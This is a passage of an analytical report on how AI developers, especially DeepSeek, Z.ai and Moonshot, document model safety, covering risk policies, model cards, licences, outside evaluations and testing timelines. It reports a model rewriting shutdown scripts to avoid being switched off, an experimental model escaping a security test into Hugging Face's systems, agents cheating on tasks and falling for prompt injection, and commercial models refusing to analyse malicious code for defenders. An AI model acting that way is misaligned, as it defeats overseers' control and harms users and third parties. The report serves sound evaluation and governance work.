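There is little evidence that the promise quickly changed what companies published. DeepSeek released its R1 model the month after signing but didn't publish a safety evaluation until September 2025. The SemiAnalysis total doesn't show whether the other signatories published more after signing, because it combines releases from before and after December 2024. But the total is only 31 results in more than five years, so any increase must have been small compared with the number of models.

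### DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, on January 20, 2025, with weights that anyone could download. It published a technical paper on how it had trained the model, but no safety evaluation until *Nature* published a revised version of the research. That delay was almost eight months, compared with 22 days for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

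DeepSeek reported that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. By then, people had been downloading R1 since January, and DeepSeek could not add safeguards to their copies. DeepSeek had not published this safety material at launch, and may have done so later because an academic journal's peer reviewers asked for it.

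The *Nature* supplement also included details about training data that many US companies keep secret. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek admitted that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also describes, in a separate public notice, how it tries to keep personal information out of its training data. A company can be open about data and privacy while publishing very little about severe risks.

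On November 25, 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the version of the model dated August 13. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. According to the assessment, the two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the results. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms were unusually good, since the Future of Life Institute had found that summer that almost none of the leading companies arranged truly independent reviews.

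Concordia tested five areas of risk and, separately, how well the safeguards withstood jailbreaks. It ran the tests with and without DeepSeek's guardrails, the extra filters that DeepSeek runs around the model on its own servers. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but can't complete an attack on a live target alone |
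| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory problems |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models about hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Easier to catch than its predecessor, but more willing than other models to persuade people on harmful topics |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long periods |

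Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Its safeguards were a bigger problem. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The guardrails help people who use DeepSeek's own service, but they are not part of the download.

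In the most striking result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might treat the situation as a game. The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that the model can and sometimes will do this, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

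Concordia tested the model through an API, without access to its inner workings. Someone who downloads the open weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and tests of this kind can't measure how dangerous the retrained model would be.

The assessment improves on what DeepSeek published with R1 and covers most of the subjects that a good system card would. But it came out more than three months after the model it describes, so a bank or hospital that adopted V4 Pro in August would not have had it.

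### DeepSeek's risk policy

About a week after the assessment, on December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as the first Chinese one on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight releases.

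DeepSeek now approves its online service and its downloads separately, so it could offer a model online without releasing the weights. This makes sense because it can filter or withdraw a model on its own service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that before DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it must test the model without the service's filters, as a downloader would run it.

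The policy has three tiers. DeepSeek assigns one in each area of risk by comparing the model with its competitors:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of "red lines", safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
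| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk that it considers unacceptable. Some come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. Concordia therefore helped write the standard as well as test the model. That doesn't discredit its findings, but a second outside tester would make them stronger.

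The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If Moonshot released an open-weight model that was better at hacking, DeepSeek could move one of its own unreleased models from L2 down to L1. This has some logic, since an attacker could use the Moonshot model anyway. But if several companies used the same rule, one careless competitor could lead the rest to release riskier models, each calculating that it added little risk. DeepSeek plans to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which may help.

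Concordia's results suggest how lenient L1 could be. V4 Pro 0813 was below the best open-weight models in every area Concordia tested, so it would probably have been rated L1 in all of them. DeepSeek could then have released it without the red-line analysis or committee vote, despite its weak resistance to jailbreaks and its behaviour in the shutdown tests.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the staff who manage releases. The committee is less independent, because it includes people whose teams want to launch the product. The government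 probably influenced the decision to have a committee, since Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers national measures on AI ethics review from April 2026.

For outsiders, the most useful part of the policy may be its rules on model cards. DeepSeek promises to publish a card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. For open-weight models, the card must appear at the same time as the weights. Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, lists what DeepSeek has to disclose:

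- the model's name, version, release date, size and design
- how people can get it and under what licence
- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy

The statement must name the risk areas DeepSeek covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model. If DeepSeek had applied this rule to R1, users would have had some safety results in January 2025 instead of September.

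It is less certain how much readers would have learned, because the policy requires only a summary. DeepSeek could satisfy it with several pages of scores or with one sentence for each area. It keeps its record of the L3 safety margin internal and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind it. As ChinaTechNews points out, DeepSeek also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, so readers can't compare a published score with a threshold and would have to trust DeepSeek on the most important decision, whether a frontier model is safe to give away.

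Anthropic also relies on judgment for its hardest decisions, but it publishes enough evidence for critics to dispute those decisions in detail. The first cards under DeepSeek's policy will show whether DeepSeek plans to publish that much evidence too.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Two competitors had already changed how they release models, mainly because of the models' hacking abilities. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

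Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking skill, and gave the model to selected security partners for evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai therefore published dangerous-capability results in at least one area, while xAI's release page for Grok 4.7 included none.

Z.ai's two-week delay was short, but SecureBio had only about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, and its early findings led OpenAI to fix a serious problem. The main weakness of Z.ai's restriction is that it was temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use their models that are best at hacking, whereas Z.ai's delay gave defenders a short head start before attackers could download the same model. The delay improves documentation only if Z.ai publishes what its partners found.

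Z.ai was less open about GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family. It first offered the model anonymously as Ox Alpha, which became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-4.1.

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, it said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. It planned to release the weights by November 4. According to ChinaTechNews, the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

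This is close to the principle behind DeepSeek's tiers, since both companies judge a release by what it adds to existing models. Moonshot's method has one clear advantage over filters, because the missing knowledge is also missing from the downloaded copy, but it may not work very well. Finding a bug to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit, and a skilled user could retrain the model on the data Moonshot left out. Such an announcement needs supporting test results, preferably for versions with and without the removed data.

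### The national framework and the wider shift

The companies' changes came as official guidance on severe risks was becoming more detailed. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version of its guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, in 2024. The framework has no penalties of its own. It asks service providers to tell the public about their products' capabilities, limitations, intended users and uses. It also asks developers to write detailed test reports, which they could do without publishing them.

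Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It discusses catastrophic risks in more depth and puts much more emphasis on open-source models, which Chinese developers were releasing in large numbers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). These levels bring the framework closer to DeepSeek's risk tiers, although DeepSeek compares models with their competitors and TC260 looks more at how people use them.

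The latest version, 3.0, came out in September 2026. The same month, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI. The 2024 filing tests mentioned both subjects but didn't measure them. If regulators make the guidance a filing standard, companies will have to produce results on severe risks, whether or not they publish them.

DeepSeek is therefore part of a wider change in how Chinese companies release dangerous models. Within four months, Z.ai delayed a release, Moonshot limited a model's training and DeepSeek wrote a policy that could stop it from publishing weights at all. The change is recent. In July, the Future of Life Institute named five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, and all five were American.

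DeepSeek still looks more like an exception in what it publishes. It has promised a card with safety results for every general-purpose model and has let an outside group publish unflattering findings. Z.ai and Moonshot each explained what they did with one model, which is useful but doesn't commit them to anything for the next one.

New industry promises do not always cover publication either. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a convention on AI agents. Its eight measures, listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), range from security defences and user protection to making different companies' agents work together, but none is about publishing safety tests.

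## Open-weight models: model cards, licences and outside tests

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over how people use the model, so users depend more on the model's documentation. Model cards for popular open-weight models often contain little safety evidence, and most of the licences don't restrict use. Outside groups test some of these models, which provides part of the missing evidence.

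### What changes after a download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban abusive users and tighten its filters when a new risk appears. People who download the weights are subject to neither protection and can also train away the model's refusals. Test results from the filtered service can therefore make the downloaded model look much safer than it is.

Users can also publish their own versions of a model. Suppose a software company trains a downloaded chatbot on medical notes and posts the result on Hugging Face with the original card. The card may have been accurate for the original, but nobody has tested whether the new model still refuses dangerous requests.

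A developer can't recall published weights either. OpenAI could replace the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that did badly in SecureBio's refusal test. But if it had already published that version's weights, anyone who wanted the unsafe model could have kept a copy.

The lack of control has benefits too. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026. Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Open-weight models are also widely used. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

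Good documentation for an open-weight model would need some things that matter less for a closed one:

- test results for the model without the developer's filters
- results after testers have trained the model to stop refusing, with an estimate of the effort this took
- the names of any models that the developer started from, imitated or used to generate training data
- a warning about which results may not hold for modified versions

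*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model card template in which developers would state how much effort it takes to bypass the model's safety training and which method works best. Anyone who modified the model would have to update or replace the card. The template has headings for medical advice, self-harm and child safety, but none for biological weapons. Numerical safety results are optional, so a developer could complete the template without reporting any dangerous-capability results.

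Even a complete model card can't cover everything people will build with the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know which files, tools and passwords users will give the model, but could test a few common setups.

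### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI came fairly close to this standard in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Its model card covered dangerous capabilities as well as ordinary refusals. OpenAI also trained a version of the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to imitate what a skilled and well-funded attacker might do with the download. It ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on this version and concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold in its safety framework.

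Such a test is much more useful than a refusal rate for deciding whether to publish weights, because a serious attacker will remove the refusals. It also goes further than the unfiltered tests that DeepSeek's new policy requires, which show what an ordinary downloader gets but not what an expert could modify the model to do.

The result becomes less reliable over time, because OpenAI could only try the training methods and data it had in 2025, and people who have gpt-oss can apply better ones later. A reassuring result also depends on how hard the testers tried, so readers need a fairly detailed account of the extra training to judge it.

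This kind of reassurance will also be harder to give for stronger models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol High for biological and chemical capabilities before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous, so the company couldn't have defended publishing Sol's weights with the argument it used for gpt-oss.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded foundation models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Of those models, 498 had some kind of card. Much of the cards' content is voluntary, partly because EU law exempts many open models from its documentation rules.

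The researchers searched the cards for words related to 12 categories of risk, which they took from a guide to generative AI by NIST, the US standards agency. These were the three most common categories:

| Category | Cards with at least one match | Share | Some of the words that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 288 | 57.6% | security, malware, capabilities, availability |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 256 | 51.2% | weapon, nuclear, words starting with "danger" or "capabilit" |
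| Harmful bias | 183 | 36.6% | bias, words starting with "discriminat" or "amplif" |

These matches do not show that half of the cards discuss weapons of mass destruction, because a card that advertises "strong multilingual capabilities" would also count. The word "capabilities" would match the same card to information security. "Bias" is also the name of a type of parameter in a neural network, so a technical description could count as a discussion of discrimination. The word "synthetic" counts towards the category for obscene and abusive content, so any mention of synthetic training data would match.

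A warning that the model may produce dangerous content also counts as a match, and it adds as much to these totals as 20 pages of biology test results. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of such warnings, with no account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

The search could also miss real evidence. The word list doesn't include "jailbreak", "refusal" or "red team", which are common in safety reports, and a developer may put its results in a separate document, as OpenAI did with the full gpt-oss card. But "capabilities" is a far more common word in model cards than "nuclear", so the errors probably make the cards look better than they are. The 51.2% is best treated as a loose upper limit. SemiAnalysis looked for actual test results when it studied Chinese releases, and found them for 3.6%.

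The number of safety words depended mainly on who had developed the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A company can raise its word count by pasting the same page of warnings into every card, so Meta's higher count doesn't necessarily mean that it reports more safety evidence. Meta scored poorly on risks in the Transparency Index. Because companies reuse text across cards, the study covers far fewer than 500 independent decisions. Qwen alone accounts for 96 of the models.

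Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety words. *What's documented in AI?* found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, but the two findings could both be right. All 500 models in the newer study were among the most popular on the site, so it can't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. It does suggest that developers of popular models feel little pressure from users to write more about the risks.

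Chae and colleagues also note that many developers train their models partly on the output of other models but rarely disclose this consistently, and outsiders can do little about the omission. Without that disclosure, users can't tell whether a model's refusals come from the developer's own safety work or from imitating another company's model, whose blind spots it may share.

### Licences and usage policies

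A licence sets out what people may do with the weights. The two most common among the 500 models, Apache 2.0 and MIT, let anyone copy, modify, sell and redistribute a model for any purpose. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights, which end for anyone who starts a patent lawsuit over the work. Using a model under either licence to attack a hospital's computers would be a crime, but it would not breach the licence.

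| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 223 | 44.6% |
| MIT | 63 | 12.6% |
| Other permissive licence | 21 | 4.2% |
| Custom licence that includes a usage policy | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate usage policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other licence | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Meta's licence for Llama 4 includes a usage policy, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks that policy. The policies for Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion all restrict harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, but their other rules differ. DeepSeek's policy covers military use, for example, and Qwen's has rules on protecting minors.

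Only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) came with a usage policy. Chae and colleagues didn't count the Qwen policy on Alibaba's website because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the total to 202 (40.4%). Wan and colleagues found a usage policy at all 13 companies in the Transparency Index, but they were checking whether a company had published one, and people who download a model may never see it.

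Even a policy that users have seen may not bind them. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Most Qwen models also use the Apache licence, which grants broad rights with no exception for uses that Qwen's policy forbids. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides such a policy. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect model weights at all. If it doesn't, even a carefully written custom licence could be hard to enforce.

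Developers of open-weight models also have little way of knowing when someone breaks the rules. Meta can't see or switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer, whereas OpenAI can monitor and ban ChatGPT accounts.

An unenforced usage policy can still do some good. Companies with legal departments often follow such terms even if nobody checks, and a site like Hugging Face could remove modified models that openly violate them. Chae and colleagues recommend such removals and also suggest requiring users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model. This might reduce careless misuse, but it wouldn't stop someone planning a biological attack. A usage policy is some evidence of the developer's intentions but almost none of how dangerous the model is, so it should count for very little in judging whether a company documented a model's severe risks.

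### Tests by outside groups

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, so outsiders can supply missing test results more easily than they can for a closed model. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its user changes it, so its test results can stay valid longer than those for a model offered as a service. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies are modifying the safeguards on their services.

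Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, dealt with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It compared the models on the same benchmarks, which is rarely possible using developers' own model cards. On one biology benchmark, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

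Concordia AI found that open-weight models were generally about as capable and as safe as closed ones, although the strongest models were mostly closed. The exception was biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The report is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models, but it is still a good reason not to assume that every open-weight model is less safe than every closed one.

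SecureBio's results on biology are similar. It found the strongest safeguards in a handful of very capable closed models, and warned that these safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model with weak ones.

The Chinese research academy CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. CAICT made these results public, unlike the test results that Chinese companies file for their chatbots. But its accompanying safety report didn't cover chemical, biological or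 nuclear risks.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center found that the models were much easier to jailbreak than leading US models, and that agents built on them were much more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

The US agency had an obvious interest in showing that American models were better. CAICT belongs to a Chinese ministry and was criticising Chinese companies, so its findings are easier to believe. But the American finding on jailbreaks is also credible, because it matches DeepSeek's own report on R1.

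Outside tests can replace only part of a model card. Testers can measure how often a model refuses, but they usually can't find out what training data the developer used, which risks it considered or why it released the weights. Tests also tend to come after the release, when it is too late to withdraw the model, although Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 shows that developers can avoid this.

### Whether well-documented models behave better

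The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker's reports on 78 models allow a rough check of whether models with better safety documentation also behave better.

One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Another benchmark measures how often prompt injection succeeds against a model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, gives the highest and lowest scores on that test.

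The table shows some of the published scores next to each model's known documentation. A dash doesn't mean Gray Swan skipped the test.

| Model | Weights | Safety document | Runs with cheating | Chance of a successful injection in 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Full card | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Full card | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Long report | – | 2.3% |
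| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | No separate card found | – | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | Not found | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | Card | 62.8% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Unconfirmed | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Open | Unconfirmed | – | 94.3% |

The cheating results partly fit the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish the most detailed cards, made the seven models that cheated least. Grok 4.7, for which no card was found, cheated second most, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most and has a card. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, only slightly less than the 16.6% for the open-weight model that cheated least.

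Small differences between these scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the leading models and Grok 4.7 is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Google's two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, are almost equally resistant to prompt injection, although only Argon has a known safety report. Carbon's users may have less information about its safety.

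Open-weight models did badly on both tests. The four in the cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, according to Faisal, and InternetUA reports that open models were much more vulnerable than closed ones to prompt injection. Nvidia is an American company, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese developers. Some of the difference in vulnerability to prompt injection may come from developers' filters, if Gray Swan tested the closed models through the developers' own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model would have to add such filters themselves.

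Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a favourable result for Nvidia.

The most likely explanation for the overall pattern is that OpenAI and Anthropic have large safety teams, which both improve the models and produce the long reports. Publication might also help directly, if a company fixes a problem to avoid publishing an embarrassing number. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow the same companies as their documentation changed. xAI would be a good candidate because its documentation has varied so much between models.

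## The reasons developers give and the reasons others infer

Developers have explained only a few of their missing safety documents, usually by arguing that the document wasn't necessary or wasn't due yet. Outsiders suspect other reasons, including rushed launches, cost, fear of lawsuits and weak demand from customers. No single explanation fits every case, but weak demand fits the most. Cost and secrecy explain surprisingly little.

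| Explanation | Evidence that it is a real motive | Hard to reconcile with |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't at the frontier, is only a preview, or has an earlier card | OpenAI and Google said so | Grok 4, a new flagship |
| Details would help attackers or competitors | Anthropic gives this reason for redactions | DeepSeek's R1, released with its weights and training methods |
| There was too little time before launch | Testers describe short deadlines | Launches with little outside testing but a full card |
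| A report costs too much | An investor argues this for startups | Omissions by Google and OpenAI |
| Written admissions could end up in court | Inference only | OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish the most unflattering results |
| Customers don't ask for it | Some developers said so in interviews | The same two companies' long cards |
| The intended reader is a regulator | Inference from confidential reviews | Chinese filings, which barely cover severe risks |

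### The reasons companies give

If developers left out safety documents only for weaker models, previews and close variants, all their new flagships would have cards. This is roughly true of OpenAI but not of xAI. The explanation also works poorly for China, where SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 31 of 857 releases, because a new model can't rely on an earlier card if the company never published one.

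Even where these reasons are sound, they don't justify publishing nothing. A company that considers a model less dangerous than its predecessor must have some basis for thinking so and could publish a page explaining it.

Secrecy is a better reason for shortening a safety report than for not having one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, lists four main grounds for redacting the company's risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction and to try to explain each one briefly.

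Some details would clearly help an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of the adversarial prompts a company uses to test its safeguards. A company can keep those prompts private and still publish how often the safeguards failed.

The case for secrecy is stronger for models a company uses only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They recommend publishing summaries, giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors, and releasing some facts after a short delay. They concede that a regulator may still object to what a company discloses.

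Protecting trade secrets can't explain the gaps in safety documentation at companies that give their technology away, as DeepSeek did with R1. Fear of helping attackers is slightly more plausible, since criminals might use a high hacking score to choose which model to download. But they could also judge a model by trying it, so withholding the score mainly hurts people who can't run their own tests. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores anyway.

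### How long outside testers get

The evidence on testing time is better, though patchy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access times that companies and testers had disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The last row of the table comes from SecureBio's own account.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
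|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
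| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | About 3 weeks |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the model's release, but its evaluation took only three weeks.

The times in the table fell sharply by September 2024 and have since varied between a few days and three weeks. The table is a weak guide to the industry as a whole because many companies disclosed no figure and different testers do different work.

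Testers say they are under growing pressure. Some told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed testers' reliance on access that developers grant voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side".

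The evidence on motive is weaker. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers days with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Unnamed sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, so not every tester had only days. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives and doesn't show what any particular company decided.

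Short deadlines can make a system card less informative. According to miclchen, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. But Anthropic still published a system card for that model, and OpenAI published one for GPT-5.5. Time pressure therefore explains why a card contains little evidence better than it explains why a card is missing. It could explain a card that comes three weeks late, but it is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's delay of almost eight months with R1.

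Companies can also delay a launch when they want to, so they could probably wait a few days to finish a card. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to develop better protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

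### Cost, legal risk and demand

Some safety tests are very expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A startup could reasonably skip such a test, but Google and OpenAI could afford it, and they have still released important models without cards. AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than Google or Amazon, published risk results with its flagship model in 2025, when neither of them did.

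Cost is more convincing as a reason not to write a full report for every variant. The nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis studied averaged 95 releases each, and writing 95 long system cards would be a poor use of a safety team's time. One good report for each family of similar models would cost much less.

The evidence on legal risk is mostly indirect. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies worry about giving material to people who might sue them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal on outside reviews, similarly argues that developers may be more willing to host reviewers who keep their findings private, partly because this limits their legal and reputational risk. Neither identifies a company that withheld a report for this reason. Companies would rarely admit to it, so their silence isn't strong evidence against the idea. A stronger objection is that OpenAI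 and Anthropic, which could lose a great deal in American courts, publish figures on how often their models deceive people or fall for attacks.

There is better evidence that companies feel pressure over what their reports conclude. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this pressure from inside the company. Under the old version, Anthropic might have had to pause or slow development if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, and he was arguing for a change he had already pushed through. Still, this is an unusually direct account of a motive. Counting documents can't detect the problem it describes, because a company under this pressure could publish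 a 300-page card on launch day with a conclusion that is too reassuring.

Weak demand for safety documentation is the explanation that fits the widest range of cases. Reuel and colleagues' interviews with developers support it for missing information on social impacts, but not on weapons or cyberattacks. The Transparency Index also gives it some support among the largest companies. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers infer that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

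Weak demand doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI write such long cards. Wan and colleagues think companies differ mainly in how much they prioritize transparency, and that shared outside pressures matter less. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the priorities differ. Founders' beliefs, large safety teams and the hope of influencing regulation could all contribute, and no study has separated their effects.

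A company may also care more about convincing officials than the public. Chinese developers file confidential assessments of their chatbots, and American companies increasingly deal with the government before a launch. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). By September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

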